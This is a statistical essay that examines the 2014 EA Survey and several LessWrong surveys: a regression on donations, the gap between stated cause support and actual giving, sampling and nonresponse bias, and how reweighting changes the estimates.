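log(1 + donation) = −2.06 + 1.27 × EA + 0.04 × takes part + 0.094 × age + 0.32 × log(1 + income)

"EA" is 1 for people who identified as effective altruists and 0 for everyone else, and "takes part" is coded the same way for participation in the community. Taking logarithms keeps a few huge donations from dominating the result, and adding a dollar allows for donations of zero, which has no logarithm. For a 30-year-old with an income of $50,000, the equation predicts a donation of roughly $70 from someone who isn't an effective altruist and $245 from someone who identifies as one but doesn't take part in the community. The second figure is about three and a half times the first at any age or income. Predicted donations rise by about 10% with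 each extra year of age and by about 25% when income doubles, which fits Alexander's explanation.

This equation covers only 347 people. The question about taking part was new in 2014, so the software dropped everyone from 2013. Branwen fitted another model to all 2,253 people, combining the two EA questions into one score and letting the software allow for missing answers. This model also linked effective altruism with larger donations.

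The size of the difference depends partly on the arbitrary choice to add one dollar to each donation before taking logarithms. Readers of the analysis objected that this makes the step from $0 to $1 count as much as the step from $99 to $199. When one of them added $100 instead, the coefficient for effective altruism fell from about 1.8 to 1.0, and with $1,000 it fell to 0.5, but it remained statistically significant both times. It's safe to conclude that effective altruists reported giving more than similar people, but the evidence that they gave three times as much is much weaker.

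The regression also doesn't show that effective altruism made people more generous. Someone who gives a lot has more reason to call themselves an effective altruist, and at least one respondent in 2013 declined the label because they hadn't donated that year. If many people did this, effective altruists would give more on average even if the movement had never changed anybody's behaviour. Alexander found that 51% of effective altruists and 47% of others had given blood, a difference that could be chance. This is some evidence against the idea that the label simply attracts generous people, though one reader had stopped giving blood because they thought it was ineffective. The 2016 survey asked whether effective altruism had caused people to make donations they otherwise wouldn't have made, and 666 people, 39% of those who answered, said it had. People can misjudge what they would otherwise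 have done, but this question addresses the movement's influence more directly than the regression does.

Branwen also pointed out that the data included few older effective altruists and that the gap might close with age. If a 20-year-old gives $60 instead of $20 but would have given $50,000 at age 50 anyway, effective altruism has added very little. People might also exaggerate their donations to look good, and effective altruists arguably have more reason to do so. Another reader thought the bias might be in the opposite direction, because effective altruists seemed to report more exact amounts, so they might have looked them up while others guessed.

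The argument about the data reflected a disagreement about what would count as hypocrisy. Branwen thought the total mattered most, because effective altruists want to do as much good as possible and a dollar does the same good whoever gives it. A reader asked about a group of 100 effective altruists in which one gives $1 million and the rest give nothing. Branwen considered that a success compared with 100 people giving $100 each, apart from the risk that the millionaire would lose interest. The reader would instead have looked at how many people gave nothing and what share of their income the others gave. Both measures are reasonable. The total shows how much the movement raised, but 99 people who preach giving and never give are hypocrites however much the hundredth gives. The critic was accusing typical effective altruists, so the median is the better measure for judging the accusation.

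### Donations compared with stated beliefs

In the 2014 EA Survey, 332 effective altruists supported work on AI risk, but only 77 had given to MIRI the year before, so less than a quarter of supporters had done so. Poverty had 579 supporters, and AMF alone had 211 donors. If donors generally supported the cause they gave to, at least a third of poverty's supporters had given to it. The proportion was lower for CFAR than for MIRI, with 45 donors compared with 411 people who supported improving rationality or science. Some people may have given to organisations that weren't on the list, and donors to poverty charities had GiveWell's recommendations to follow.

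The gap between concern and giving was even wider among LessWrong readers. In 2014, at least 706 people agreed that MIRI's mission was very important, but at most about 250 reported giving anything to MIRI or CFAR. In 2016, 271 people named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe, and 100 gave to MIRI. Another 326 people chose nuclear war, but only six gave to charities working against it, and their gifts totaled less than half of what the bug-rights joke raised. Perhaps respondents thought donations could do little to prevent a nuclear war, or didn't know of a good charity.

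Reporting no donations is weak evidence of indifference, especially in such a young group. Of the effective altruists who answered a question about student status in 2014, 44% were students, and the median donation was $200 for students and $940 for everyone else. A commenter on the report by Hurford and colleagues examined the people who had given nothing that year and found that many had donated before or had pledged part of their future income. The commenter wrote that few non-donors remained once these people were excluded.

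The donation questions also don't measure what people contribute by working on a cause instead of donating to it. In 2014, 91 effective altruists planned careers in nonprofits and 166 in research. A programmer who leaves a $150,000 job to work at MIRI for half the pay can truthfully report donating $0. But that programmer gives up $75,000 a year, probably more than anyone in the 2014 LessWrong survey gave to MIRI except the very largest donors.

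## Who was reached and who chose to answer

How well the surveys represent LessWrong readers and effective altruists depends on who heard about each survey, who chose to take it, and who finished it.

### Four faults

A textbook survey starts with a sampling frame, which is a list of everyone in the population, and picks people from it at random. None of the eight surveys worked like this, and they had four faults in common:

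- There was no list, so nobody could give each LessWrong reader or effective altruist a known chance of selection, or work out afterwards what share of them had answered.
- The advertising was uneven. Someone who read LessWrong every day in May 2014 would almost certainly have seen the EA Survey, while someone who had quietly pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can might never have heard of it.
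- People who saw a survey selected themselves. After the 2014 EA Survey's announcement, one LessWrong reader wondered whether to take it at all, since they weren't really an effective altruist. Another wrote that the questions made it obvious that they believed they should be one but didn't act like it. Other people with the same discomfort may have closed the page.
- Respondents skipped questions, so even the people in the sample are missing from some of the results.

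Many populations have no list of members to sample from. *Survey design and implementation; analysis of survey data*, a set of notes on survey methods, gives the example of people who inject drugs in a large city. Reaching enough of them by dialling random phone numbers would be very expensive. Interviewing patients at a rehabilitation clinic is easy, but the results can't give accurate estimates for drug users who never go to one. Surveying effective altruists through LessWrong has the same drawback, because it misses those who don't use the site.

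### Why more respondents don't help

The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 is the standard example of a sample that was huge but still unrepresentative. The American magazine collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to win 46 of the 48 states. In the usual account, the magazine took its names from car registrations, telephone books and its own subscriber list, so it reached too many wealthy Republicans. The paper *Sample representation in the social sciences* notes that Bryson disputed this in 1976 and argued that the error came from people not returning their ballots.

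The error from missing people is:

error = share of the population that didn't answer × (average among those who answered − average among those who didn't)

The number of respondents doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose there were 2,000 effective altruists in 2014. Of the 813 in the survey, 332 (41%) supported work on AI risk. If 25% of the other 1,187 did, the true figure was about 31%, and the survey's figure was more than nine percentage points too high. A random sample of 813 people would usually be within about three and a half points of the true figure. With ten times as many respondents from a movement ten times as large, random error would shrink to about one point, but the error from people missing from the survey would still be about nine points.

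More respondents do help if they make up a larger share of the population. Hurford and colleagues defended their survey by arguing that 813 people was a lot compared with Todd's estimate of one to two thousand effective altruists in the world. If there were only 1,000, support for AI work must have been between 33% and 52%, whatever the other 187 people thought. But if there were 2,000, it could have been anywhere from 17% to 76%. The defence is therefore strong only at the bottom of Todd's range, and that range may be too low because the survey defined effective altruists more loosely.

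### How the 2014 EA Survey travelled

The link appeared on LessWrong, Slate Star Codex, Animal Charity Evaluators, the Effective Altruism Blog, the EA Facebook groups and several personal Facebook pages. The student network THINK and some local groups also shared it, and it went to the mailing lists of the research organisation Leverage and the 2013 EA Summit, and to those of MIRI and CFAR alumni.

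Hurford and colleagues attributed the absence of GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism to "poor planning on our part" and the needs of those groups. The survey link also didn't appear on the websites of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or Peter Singer's charity, The Life You Can Save. The survey therefore went directly to several groups close to the rationalist community, but some of the main organisations devoted to giving and careers didn't advertise it.

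The questionnaire asked people how they had found the survey, and their answers often differed from the software's record of the link they had used.

| Route | According to the link | According to the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 288 | 139 |
| EA Facebook group | 165 | 160 |
| Personal contact, or a friend | 121 | 58 |
| Elsewhere on Facebook | 1 | 34 |
| Local group | not tracked | 25 |
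| EA organisation | not tracked | 12 |
| EA Profiles website | 7 | not listed |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 4 | 5 |
| Other venues | not tracked | 6 |
| Untracked or unspecified | 228 | 282 |

The link counts add up to 814, one more than the sample.

The EA Facebook group's link was used by 165 people, and 160 people said they had found the survey in the group, but these were mostly different people. Hurford and colleagues report that only 36 of the 165 who used the link (21.8%) named the group. The other 124 people who named it must have used another link. Of the 288 people who used the LessWrong link, 130 (45.1%) said they had found the survey on LessWrong.

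Hurford and colleagues doubted that many people had lied. They suggested that friends had passed links on, that many people read both LessWrong and the Facebook group, and that some had misremembered. All three explanations are plausible. If friends often passed links on, the number of people who used the LessWrong link overstates the number who found the survey on LessWrong. But the 228 people whose route is unknown could also include some LessWrong readers.

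The 228 untracked people weren't simply a mixture of the other groups. Of the 239 people outside the three large groups, nearly all of them untracked, about 115 (48%) were vegetarian or vegan, compared with 21% of those who used the LessWrong link and 35% of those who used the Facebook link. Many of the untracked people may have come through animal-welfare groups, since Animal Charity Evaluators had shared the survey but only four people used its link.

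### Surveying Christians in Oxford

Gregory Lewis, who had given feedback on the analysis, posted a long criticism on 17 March 2015, the day Hurford and colleagues published their results. He asked readers to imagine surveying Christians in Oxford by going round the churches. The Catholic priest enthusiastically promises to mention the survey after his sermon. The Anglican vicar is unavailable, but a secretary will put a notice in the newsletter, and the evangelical pastor politely declines. In this example, the survey would show that Oxford's Christians are overwhelmingly Catholic and strongly opposed to abortion.

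LessWrong had put the survey on its main page, whereas Giving What We Can hadn't emailed its members. Lewis expected the results to be slanted towards the causes LessWrong readers cared about, the places they lived and the way they had discovered effective altruism. This bias mattered because it affected the things the survey was supposed to measure. Reaching too many left-handed people would have done little harm, because handedness has nothing to do with which charity somebody supports.

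He also thought that nobody could estimate the size of the bias. He wouldn't have been surprised if the survey had oversampled LessWrong readers by 5–10%, or by a factor of three. To show why this matters, he imagined somebody who thinks that half of effective altruists are men and expects the survey to overstate this by 15 points. They therefore expect a result of 65%, but the survey reports 90%. Lewis thought this person should raise their estimate of the true share only to about 52%, and otherwise conclude that the survey was more biased than they had expected. (He put the new estimate of the bias at 28 points, but it has to be 38 for the figures to add up.)

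The usual rule for dividing up a surprise like this, if both uncertainties follow bell curves, is:

change in the estimate = surprise × V(true share) / [V(true share) + V(bias)]

V is the variance, which measures how unsure the person was beforehand. The surprise is 25 points and the estimate moves by two points, so Lewis's imaginary reader must have been about three and a half times as unsure about the bias as about the true share of men (comparing standard deviations, the square roots of the variances). If the reader had been equally unsure about both, the estimate would have risen to 62.5%.

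His example therefore works best for things people already know fairly well. Anyone who had been to a few meetups could guess the movement's gender balance, but they would know much less about how much members gave or how many supported AI research, so even a badly biased survey should change their mind more on those questions. Lewis also argued that the survey might leave people who reason imperfectly with worse estimates than they started with, and that it wasn't worth the couple of hundred hours respondents had probably spent on it. Misuse is a real danger, but it seems a better reason to report the data carefully than to not collect it.

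The survey team had answered some of this in advance. Their report records that Lewis and another adviser, Bernadette Young, had already disagreed with the team's view that its recruitment strategy was the best available. Besides arguing that LessWrong respondents supported much the same causes as others, Hurford and colleagues pointed out that people who came through different links donated similar amounts. They also thought that the realistic alternatives were smaller surveys and anecdotes, and that their sample was probably more representative than any one person's impression of the movement. They accepted that they could have missed an entire group, such as less committed members of student societies, and comparing the groups they did reach could not reveal such a gap.

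Lewis also criticised the analysis. In September 2014 the team had registered a plan to use regressions to examine, for example, how people's route into effective altruism related to their donations and careers. They dropped the regressions because respondents could name several causes and several groups that had influenced them, which made the models hard to build. They mostly published simple totals and percentages, a change Lewis called "a bit of a red flag". Percentages for the whole sample depend on having the right mix of people, while a comparison of LessWrong readers with animal advocates can still be informative if the sample has too many of one group.

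One commenter suggested treating the EA Facebook group as representative and using it to measure the bias in everything else. David Moss, one of the analysts, had strongly expected the group to be unrepresentative, and said that the team would have used a reliable sampling frame if one had existed. Lewis agreed that the group was far from perfect but trusted it more than the full sample on questions about causes, because supporters of animal welfare and supporters of poverty relief were probably about equally likely to use Facebook. But he warned against selecting only the people who had used the Facebook link, because members who also read LessWrong might have taken the survey there first, which would leave too few LessWrong readers in the selected group.

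### Which results the dispute affects

Lewis's factor of three gives a way to test the results. People who used the LessWrong link were 35% of the sample. If their true share of the movement was a third of that, about 12%, giving them less weight changes the results as follows:

| Result | LessWrong link | Everyone else | As reported | With LessWrong at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported poverty | 66% | 74% | 71% | 73% |
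| Vegetarian or vegan | 21% | 40% | 33% | 37% |
| Men, among answerers | 85% | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| First heard of EA through LessWrong | at most 89% | at least 0% | 31% | 10–31% |

The defence of the survey works well for poverty's lead over other causes. LessWrong readers were less likely than other respondents to favour poverty relief, so correcting for their over-representation would only raise its share of support.

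The survey doesn't reliably show what share of effective altruists discovered the movement through LessWrong. Hurford and colleagues don't report how many people who used the LessWrong link had also first heard of effective altruism there. If all 255 people who discovered the movement through LessWrong used that link, the true share could be as low as 10%. The survey's figure of 31% would hold only if people who used other links were just as likely to have discovered effective altruism on LessWrong, which is hard to believe.

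Support for AI work lies somewhere in between. Hurford and colleagues don't seem to have published a breakdown by referrer, although the LessWrong group was probably more likely to support work on other existential risks. If 60% of that group supported AI work, about 30% of everyone else did, and the adjusted figure would be 34% instead of 41%. Lewis was probably right that the survey inflated concern about AI, but on these assumptions it didn't do so enormously.

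Bias in who was reached and who answered also affects counts less than percentages. One commenter thought the survey was useful because it raised the known minimum for the movement's total donations and for the number of effective altruists on LessWrong. If 332 different people said they supported AI work, there were at least that many supporters, however the team found them. Lewis agreed, though he hadn't found most of these minimums very surprising.

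All these adjustments assume that the people who answered from each group were typical of it. If the respondents were the keenest LessWrong readers and Facebook members, every column in the table is wrong, and changing the weights can't fix that.

### Where people stopped answering

In the 2014 EA Survey, more respondents skipped questions later in the questionnaire. Of the 813 effective altruists, only 32 skipped the question about moral philosophy and 51 skipped the one about diet. But 149 did not give their gender, 153 did not say whether they were students, and 225 did not say how much they had donated in 2013.

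A commenter on the report by Hurford and colleagues found it strange that nearly a fifth of people didn't state their gender, and cited a study in which 2–5% skipped questions of this kind. The commenter then noticed that blanks became much more common from the questions about income and donations onwards. People may have stopped to look up their finances and never returned. Ash confirmed that the software saved answers each time someone pressed "Continue", so anyone who gave up halfway was counted only for the pages they had completed.

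Many of the people missing from the gender figures had no objection to stating their gender but had left the survey before reaching the question, so they may still differ from those who finished. The donation figures have an additional problem, because people who gave little might not want to admit it. Hurford and colleagues therefore thought their figures probably overstated donations, although 127 effective altruists reported giving nothing, which suggested that people were more forthcoming than the team had expected.

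Saving partial answers also meant that someone who gave up and later started again could be counted twice. Ash looked for repeated names and email addresses and deleted the few duplicates he found. He hadn't recorded IP addresses, to protect people's privacy, so he could have missed duplicates with neither a name nor an email address.

### Lurkers and absent members on LessWrong

LessWrong's organisers had an easier task than the EA team because they could show a notice to everyone who visited the site. But in 2012, Alexander found that many people he knew who were closely associated with LessWrong hadn't heard of the survey until he told them in person. He concluded that the community might now include people who didn't check the site often, "if at all".

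Keeping the survey open longer wouldn't have brought these people in. Only about five people a day were responding in the last week of the 2012 survey, and Alexander estimated that ten more days would have raised the total from 1,195 to at most about 1,250. *2014 Survey Results* describes a similar decline, to about ten responses a day by the end. Most people willing to respond to a post on LessWrong had already done so, and people who didn't visit the site were no more likely to see the post in its fifth week than in its first.

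Lurkers, who read the site but never posted, made up 46% of respondents in 2012, including 407 people with no account. They may have been an even larger share of readers, and they had less reason to take part. Readers traditionally upvoted people who commented that they had taken the survey, and in 2016 one respondent openly asked for their "free internet points". People without an account couldn't receive these upvotes.

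Alexander's blog had a similar pattern. In *2014 SSC Survey Results* (2015), he reported that 649 people took a survey meant for Slate Star Codex readers who weren't part of LessWrong, when the blog was getting about 10,000 hits a day. One reader can account for several hits, but the respondents must still have been a small fraction of the readership. About a third of them were commenters. It's very unlikely that a third of all readers commented, so commenters were probably much more willing than lurkers to take the survey.

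Missing lurkers and missing committed members could bias the results in opposite directions. In 2011, people who had read more of the Sequences and earned more karma more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. If the surveys had too few lurkers, they probably overstated the share of readers who named AI. But the committed members who had moved to meetups and chat channels may also have been especially worried about AI, and leaving them out would understate the share of the wider community who named it. The survey data are not enough to tell which effect was larger.

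Long questionnaires also led people to skip questions. In 2012, six people skipped the question about their sex, while 240 skipped Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* includes an analysis of blank answers from 2014, which found that people skipped more questions towards the end and avoided any that took effort. They most often skipped the question asking for a link to their favourite LessWrong post, followed by the questions about the ratio of finger lengths, which required a ruler.

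Some respondents skipped questions they found unclear. In 2016, one skipped everything about the singularity because they thought the term was too poorly defined. Another skipped the global warming question because it was vague, and wondered whether the vagueness would bias the sample of people who did answer. It probably would, and the singularity question probably has the same problem. Respondents who think the singularity is a meaningless idea are likely to be more sceptical about advanced AI than those who confidently give a date, so the median date probably comes from a group that takes the idea more seriously than respondents as a whole.

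### New recruitment methods in 2015 and 2016

For the second EA Survey, the team tried to correct the faults Lewis had identified. In *From the EA Survey team*, they asked the community whether to begin with a selected group, and how to reach people on the fringes of the movement or supporters of effective poverty charities who had not heard of effective altruism. They had already asked Lewis for advice about the initial sample and planned to follow it.

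In 2015 the team first opened the survey only in the EA Facebook group and told members not to share it, so that they could be fairly confident that all the early respondents belonged to the group and could compare later respondents with them. In 2014, someone who used the Facebook link could have got it from a friend, and a member of the group could have taken the survey through LessWrong. The team also extended the 2015 deadline from the end of December to the end of January, because some student groups wanted to put the survey in their newsletters after the holidays. That gave the team a better chance of reaching the students they feared they had missed the first time.

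The early respondents had still chosen to answer, and Cundy warned that they weren't necessarily representative even of the Facebook group. The staged release made it easier to detect differences between groups, but it couldn't show each group's share of the whole movement, which was needed to correct the percentages. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, written for later editions of the survey, explains that opinion pollsters can adjust online samples by checking them against a census or an election result. Effective altruism had no equivalent, so there was little scope for similar adjustments.

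Elo asked readers to share the 2016 LessWrong survey with friends who were less connected to the site but still moved in related circles, and to encourage them to take it. A notice also went up on the EA Forum. More than twice as many respondents were listed under Slate Star Codex as under LessWrong itself, so the appeal evidently reached people outside the site, including the kind Alexander had worried about in 2012. But these outside respondents weren't a random sample of former members, because they had to still know someone who read LessWrong or follow a blog or forum where the link appeared.

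Asking members to recruit their friends can be part of a more rigorous method called respondent-driven sampling, the solution proposed in the notes on surveying drug users. Researchers start with a few members of a hidden population and have them recruit others. They record who recruited whom and how many other members each person knows, so they can give less weight to well-connected people, who are easier to reach. The LessWrong organisers didn't set up such a system, so they couldn't make that correction.

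A power cut of about three hours may also have affected the response counts. At least one person lost their place partway through the survey, and an organiser told them to start a new one and continue from where they had stopped, accepting that this would distort the response rate. Anyone who did so would have been counted as two respondents, one missing the later answers and the other missing the earlier ones.

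## How the samples compare with other counts

Hurford, Reese and colleagues compared their 2014 sample with six other sources: a random sample from Facebook, the 2013 LessWrong survey, figures from three EA organisations, and a small set of interviews. They concluded that they "benchmark well compared to past surveys". But most of these comparisons could have missed a large bias, and the one with hundreds of people in each sample showed clear differences.

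### Two hundred Facebook messages

About two months after the survey opened, the team picked 200 names at random from the membership list of the EA Facebook group. They messaged each person, explained why a random sample was valuable, and offered a chance to win $250. Twenty-eight people (14%) took the survey. Hurford and colleagues compared them with the 165 people who had used the group's link unprompted:

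| | Used the link unprompted (165) | Random sample (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported existential risk | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| Supported poverty | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| Supported environmentalism | 43.6% | 53.6% |
| Vegetarian or vegan | 35.2% | 32.1% |
| Men | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Students | 53.4% | 34.6% |
| Median donation, excluding students | $905 | $700 |

The figures for existential risk are almost identical, but 39.3% is just 11 people out of 28. The usual 95% margin of error is:

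margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.393 × 0.607 / 28) ≈ 18 percentage points

The result is therefore compatible with true support anywhere from 21% to 57%. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 20 points, because the larger group also has some random error. The groups would have had to differ by about 28 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hurford and colleagues recognised the problem and noted that even the large gap in student numbers wasn't statistically significant.

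A margin of error of five percentage points would have required about 370 answers. At the same response rate, that would have meant messaging about 2,600 people, more than half of the group's 4,247 members.

The margin of error also covers only random sampling error, and 172 of the 200 people sampled didn't answer. If none of them supported work on existential risk, the true figure for the 200 was 5.5%, and if all of them did, it was 91.5%. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Some of them may have been fake accounts, since the group's administrators thought many accounts were spam. If half the 200 accounts were fake, the response rate among real members was 28%.

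Even a perfect response rate would have shown only whether the survey had captured the Facebook group, not whether the group resembled effective altruists outside it.

### LessWrong's effective altruists in two surveys

The comparison with the 2013 LessWrong survey used much larger samples. Hurford and colleagues compared the 432 effective altruists in Alexander's public data with those who had reached their own survey through the LessWrong link. They give the size of the second group as 277 in this comparison and 288 elsewhere.

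| | LessWrong link, 2014 EA Survey | EAs in the 2013 LessWrong survey |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 27.2 | 25.0 |
| Students | 33.0% | 46.1% |
| Men | 84.5% | 89.5% |
| Vegetarian or vegan | 21.2% | 23.4% |
| Consequentialists | 76.1% | 78.7% |
| Atheists | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Median income, excluding students | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Median donation, excluding students | $1,000 | $50 |

The differences in age and student share are far too large to be due to chance. Most of the answers were given between five months and a year apart, so ageing explains only a small part of the 2.2-year age gap. Hurford and colleagues suggested that the movement had become more diverse, or that the two surveys had attracted different people. The second explanation seems more likely, because someone who loosely agrees with effective altruism might tick a box about it in a LessWrong survey but ignore a whole questionnaire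 on the subject.

Hurford and colleagues also marked the differences in diet, moral philosophy and religion as significant at the 1% level, which must be a mistake. With samples of this size, a gap of 2.2 points in the share of vegetarians and vegans would turn up by chance about half the time. Chance could also easily produce the gaps for consequentialists and atheists.

The $50 median is also suspicious. It equals the median for all respondents to the 2013 LessWrong survey. Branwen found a median of $100 for effective altruists across 2013 and 2014, students included, and those with jobs should have given more than that. The analysts may have forgotten to limit the LessWrong figure to employed effective altruists. A guide to the project's code, .impact's *The 2014 EA Survey*, lists the script and data file used for this comparison, so anyone with both could check. The EA Survey probably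 attracted bigger donors, but the twentyfold gap isn't reliable.

Hurford and colleagues admitted in their appendix that they "did not do a good job" of capturing LessWrong's effective altruists, yet in their conclusion they cite accurately captured subpopulations as a reason to trust their survey. The evidence better supports the admission, though the admission depends on assuming that the LessWrong survey was more accurate. Both samples consisted of volunteers, so the comparison shows that at least one was unrepresentative, but not which. The comparison also can't be used to check the figures on causes, because the LessWrong survey didn't ask about them.

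The team made a similar comparison in 2017 with readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. McGeoch and Hurford compared effective altruists who had reached that year's EA Survey through the blog with those in the blog's own survey, which 5,500 people had taken about two months earlier. The two groups matched on many demographic questions, but those in the EA Survey were more often consequentialists, gave slightly more and earned slightly less. In both years, the EA Survey recorded larger donations than a general survey of the same readership, which would be expected if committed people are more willing to answer questions about effective altruism.

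### The users of 80,000 Hours

The 80,000 Hours survey of early 2014 is a useful check on LessWrong's importance because 80,000 Hours advertised it through its own social media, blog and newsletters. It also contacted about twenty people individually. An email to members worked best, quickly producing about fifty responses.

Hurford and colleagues report that LessWrong ranked second in that survey, behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, and first in their own. The 80,000 Hours write-up lists LessWrong third, after 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Hurford and colleagues evidently combined those two, which both belonged to the Centre. The LessWrong entry also includes CFAR and MIRI, although LessWrong was the largest part of it.

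The 80,000 Hours survey and the EA Survey ranked the routes into effective altruism similarly, but their percentages may differ widely. 80,000 Hours had introduced 34 of the 165 active supporters in its survey to effective altruism. If the write-up lists the routes in order of size, LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI together introduced at most 34 (21%). In the EA Survey, 31% named LessWrong alone. LessWrong's true share could well lie between the two figures, because 80,000 Hours expected its survey to exaggerate its own role and that of Giving What We Can.

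The check on causes is weaker because 80,000 Hours and the EA Survey used different questions. According to Hurford and colleagues, the leading causes among 80,000 Hours users were, in order, global health, promoting effective altruism, existential risk, factory farming and better decision-making. Existential risk came third there and fifth in the EA Survey, so LessWrong's readers may not have inflated its ranking much. However, 80,000 Hours asked whether people had worked for, donated to or volunteered for an organisation in each area, and 27 of the 165 supporters selected nothing. It also had a single option for existential risk, while the EA Survey split it between AI and everything else. Between 332 and 441 people in the EA Survey ticked at least one of those two boxes, which would put a combined option anywhere from second to fifth.

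Hurford and colleagues also compared donations by people who were earning to give. 80,000 Hours had randomly picked ten of its 39 and found a median donation of about $703 a year, compared with $1,807 in the EA Survey. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with a sample of ten, only a very large difference would have been.

### Pledgers, GiveWell donors and friends of the interviewers

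Giving What We Can had 644 members in November 2014. Hurford and colleagues found only 72 respondents who had given a tenth of their income in 2013 (84 in the main part of their report), and worried that their survey had missed much of the organisation's membership.

They may have, but these numbers can't show it. Student members could pledge 1% instead of 10%, some members didn't keep their pledge, and others had joined after 2013. The count of large givers also covers only the 362 respondents who reported usable figures and an income above $10,000. If the other 451 respondents were as likely to give a tenth of their income as those 362, the sample contained about 190 people who gave that much. That estimate is probably too high, because the 451 include people with very low incomes, but it shows that unanswered questions could account for much of the shortfall.

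Asking respondents whether they belong to a group of known size gives a better estimate of a survey's coverage. In the 2018 EA Survey, 843 respondents said they belonged to Giving What We Can, equal to 19% of its roughly 4,400 members. Rethink Priorities thought this was a poor guide to the survey's overall reach, because many people who take the pledge have little to do with the community. The following year, it found response rates of about 40% in more involved groups, including active EA Forum users, regular attendees of local groups, and staff at several EA organisations. If rates differed this much in 2014, a regular forum user was about twice as likely to be in the sample as someone who had taken the pledge but was otherwise little involved.

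The comparison with GiveWell covers both the size of donations and the age of donors:

| | GiveWell's donors | EA Survey donors |
|---|---|---|
| Gave $100,000 or more | 6 of 8,406 | 9 of 461 |
| Gave less than $1,000 | 85% | 52% |
| In their twenties, among those who gave at least $2,000 | 35% | 67% |
| Aged 40 or over, among those who gave at least $2,000 | 30% | 12% |

Hurford and colleagues write that they limited this comparison to respondents whom GiveWell had helped draw into effective altruism, but they can't have done so for the donation sizes. Only 267 people credited GiveWell, while the counts add up to 461, the number of effective altruists who reported giving anything (588 minus the 127 who gave nothing). The nine largest donors may therefore have had no connection with GiveWell. At least three of them can't have been among GiveWell's six, so the table doesn't support the claim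 that the survey was "just as representative of big donors as GiveWell is".

The age gap is real but hard to interpret. GiveWell's older donors might be effective altruists whom the survey missed, or people who wanted a good charity and had never heard of the movement. Hurford and colleagues favoured the second explanation and decided that the mismatch should not change anyone's trust in the survey. That is reasonable, but it also means that a match with GiveWell's figures couldn't have validated the sample.

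Charity Science interviewed 42 effective altruists in 2013, mostly through personal contacts. Three quarters were men, the same share as in the 2014 survey, though the margin of error for such a small sample is 13 percentage points. The median interviewee gave 10% of their income, compared with 3.3% in the survey. Hurford and colleagues thought the survey's figure was more accurate because the interviewers probably knew unusually generous people. They were probably right, but the same doubt about sampling personal contacts applies to the matching share of men.

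### Changing the weights

None of these sources gives the true mix of effective altruists, but the survey results can still show how much a different mix would change a percentage. In the three groups that Hurford and colleagues could track, 45.5% of the people from LessWrong supported existential risk as a cause, as did 40.0% of those from the Facebook group and 33.9% of those the team had contacted personally. This category probably excludes AI risk. LessWrong accounted for half of these 574 people, and overall support was 41.5%.

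Suppose that LessWrong should have made up only 20% and the other two groups 40% each:

0.2 × 45.5% + 0.4 × 40.0% + 0.4 × 33.9% ≈ 38.7%

Cutting LessWrong's weight by more than half lowers the result by less than three percentage points. Any choice of weights would give a result between 33.9% and 45.5%, the figures for the least and most supportive groups.

The groups have to be fairly similar for this to work. McGeoch and Hurford give an invented example in which Slate Star Codex has 500 effective altruists, all men, and Facebook has 1,000, all women. If 400 of the men and 100 of the women take the survey, 80% of respondents are men, although men make up only 33% of the effective altruists in the two groups.

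If the survey missed a group entirely, including that group can move the result outside the range of the known groups. The table starts from 41.5% and uses invented levels of support for the missing group.

| Missing group's share of the movement | If 20% of it supports existential risk | If 60% does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 43% |
| 25% | 36% | 46% |
| 50% | 31% | 51% |

If the survey missed half the movement, and only 20% of those people supported existential risk as a cause, true support would be about 31%, or 29% starting from the reweighted figure of 38.7%. A small missing group would matter much less. At the same 20% support, it would have to make up about 13% of the movement to lower the result as much as cutting LessWrong's weight did.

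If the column does exclude AI, only 26% of the 239 effective altruists outside the three tracked groups supported existential risk as a cause, which is not far from the invented figure of 20%. Including this group lowers the figure for the whole sample to 37.0%, a larger change than reweighting produced.

For the 2020 survey, Rethink Priorities adopted this kind of sensitivity test as its main approach. It compared results by referrer, by how involved people were in the movement, and by how long they took to respond, on the theory that slow responders resemble people who never respond. The share of men ranged from 59% among people who used a link shared by another respondent to 83% among those who had signed up for emails after an earlier survey. Rethink Priorities considered this range too wide to be a realistic estimate of the uncertainty, since neither group could plausibly make up nearly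 the whole movement. But the range could also be too narrow, because it excludes groups that the survey didn't reach.

### The share who first heard through LessWrong

The share of effective altruists who first heard of the movement through LessWrong, 31%, is much more sensitive to the weights. Hurford and colleagues didn't publish this figure by referrer, so the table shows results under three assumptions about the 288 people who used the LessWrong link. The total must come to 255 under each assumption.

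| Assumed share of LessWrong-link users who first heard there | Implied share of everyone else | Overall, if LessWrong-link users were 20% of the movement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 29% |
| 60% | 16% | 25% |
| 80% | 5% | 20% |

The same change in weights, from 35% of the full sample to 20%, lowers support for existential risk by only two points, from 37% to 35%. The effect of a change in weights is:

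change in the result = change in LessWrong's weight × (figure for LessWrong-link users − figure for everyone else)

The difference in brackets is about 13 points for existential risk, but for first hearing of effective altruism through LessWrong it is 44 points in the middle row of the table and 75 in the bottom row. In a comment on the report by Hurford and colleagues, Gregory Lewis also guessed that the groups would differ more in how they had heard of effective altruism than in the characteristics the team had published.

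Asking people where they discovered effective altruism comes close to asking how they found the survey. Someone who discovered effective altruism on LessWrong has visited the site, and was therefore more likely to see the survey link there. Caring about existential risk is much less closely tied to reading any particular website.

Missing groups have a similar effect. Suppose the survey missed as many people as it reached, mostly members of Giving What We Can and student groups, and only 5% of those missed had first heard of the movement on LessWrong. The true share who first heard of it there would then be 18%. LessWrong would still be an important source, but the claim that it introduced nearly a third of effective altruists would be a large overestimate.

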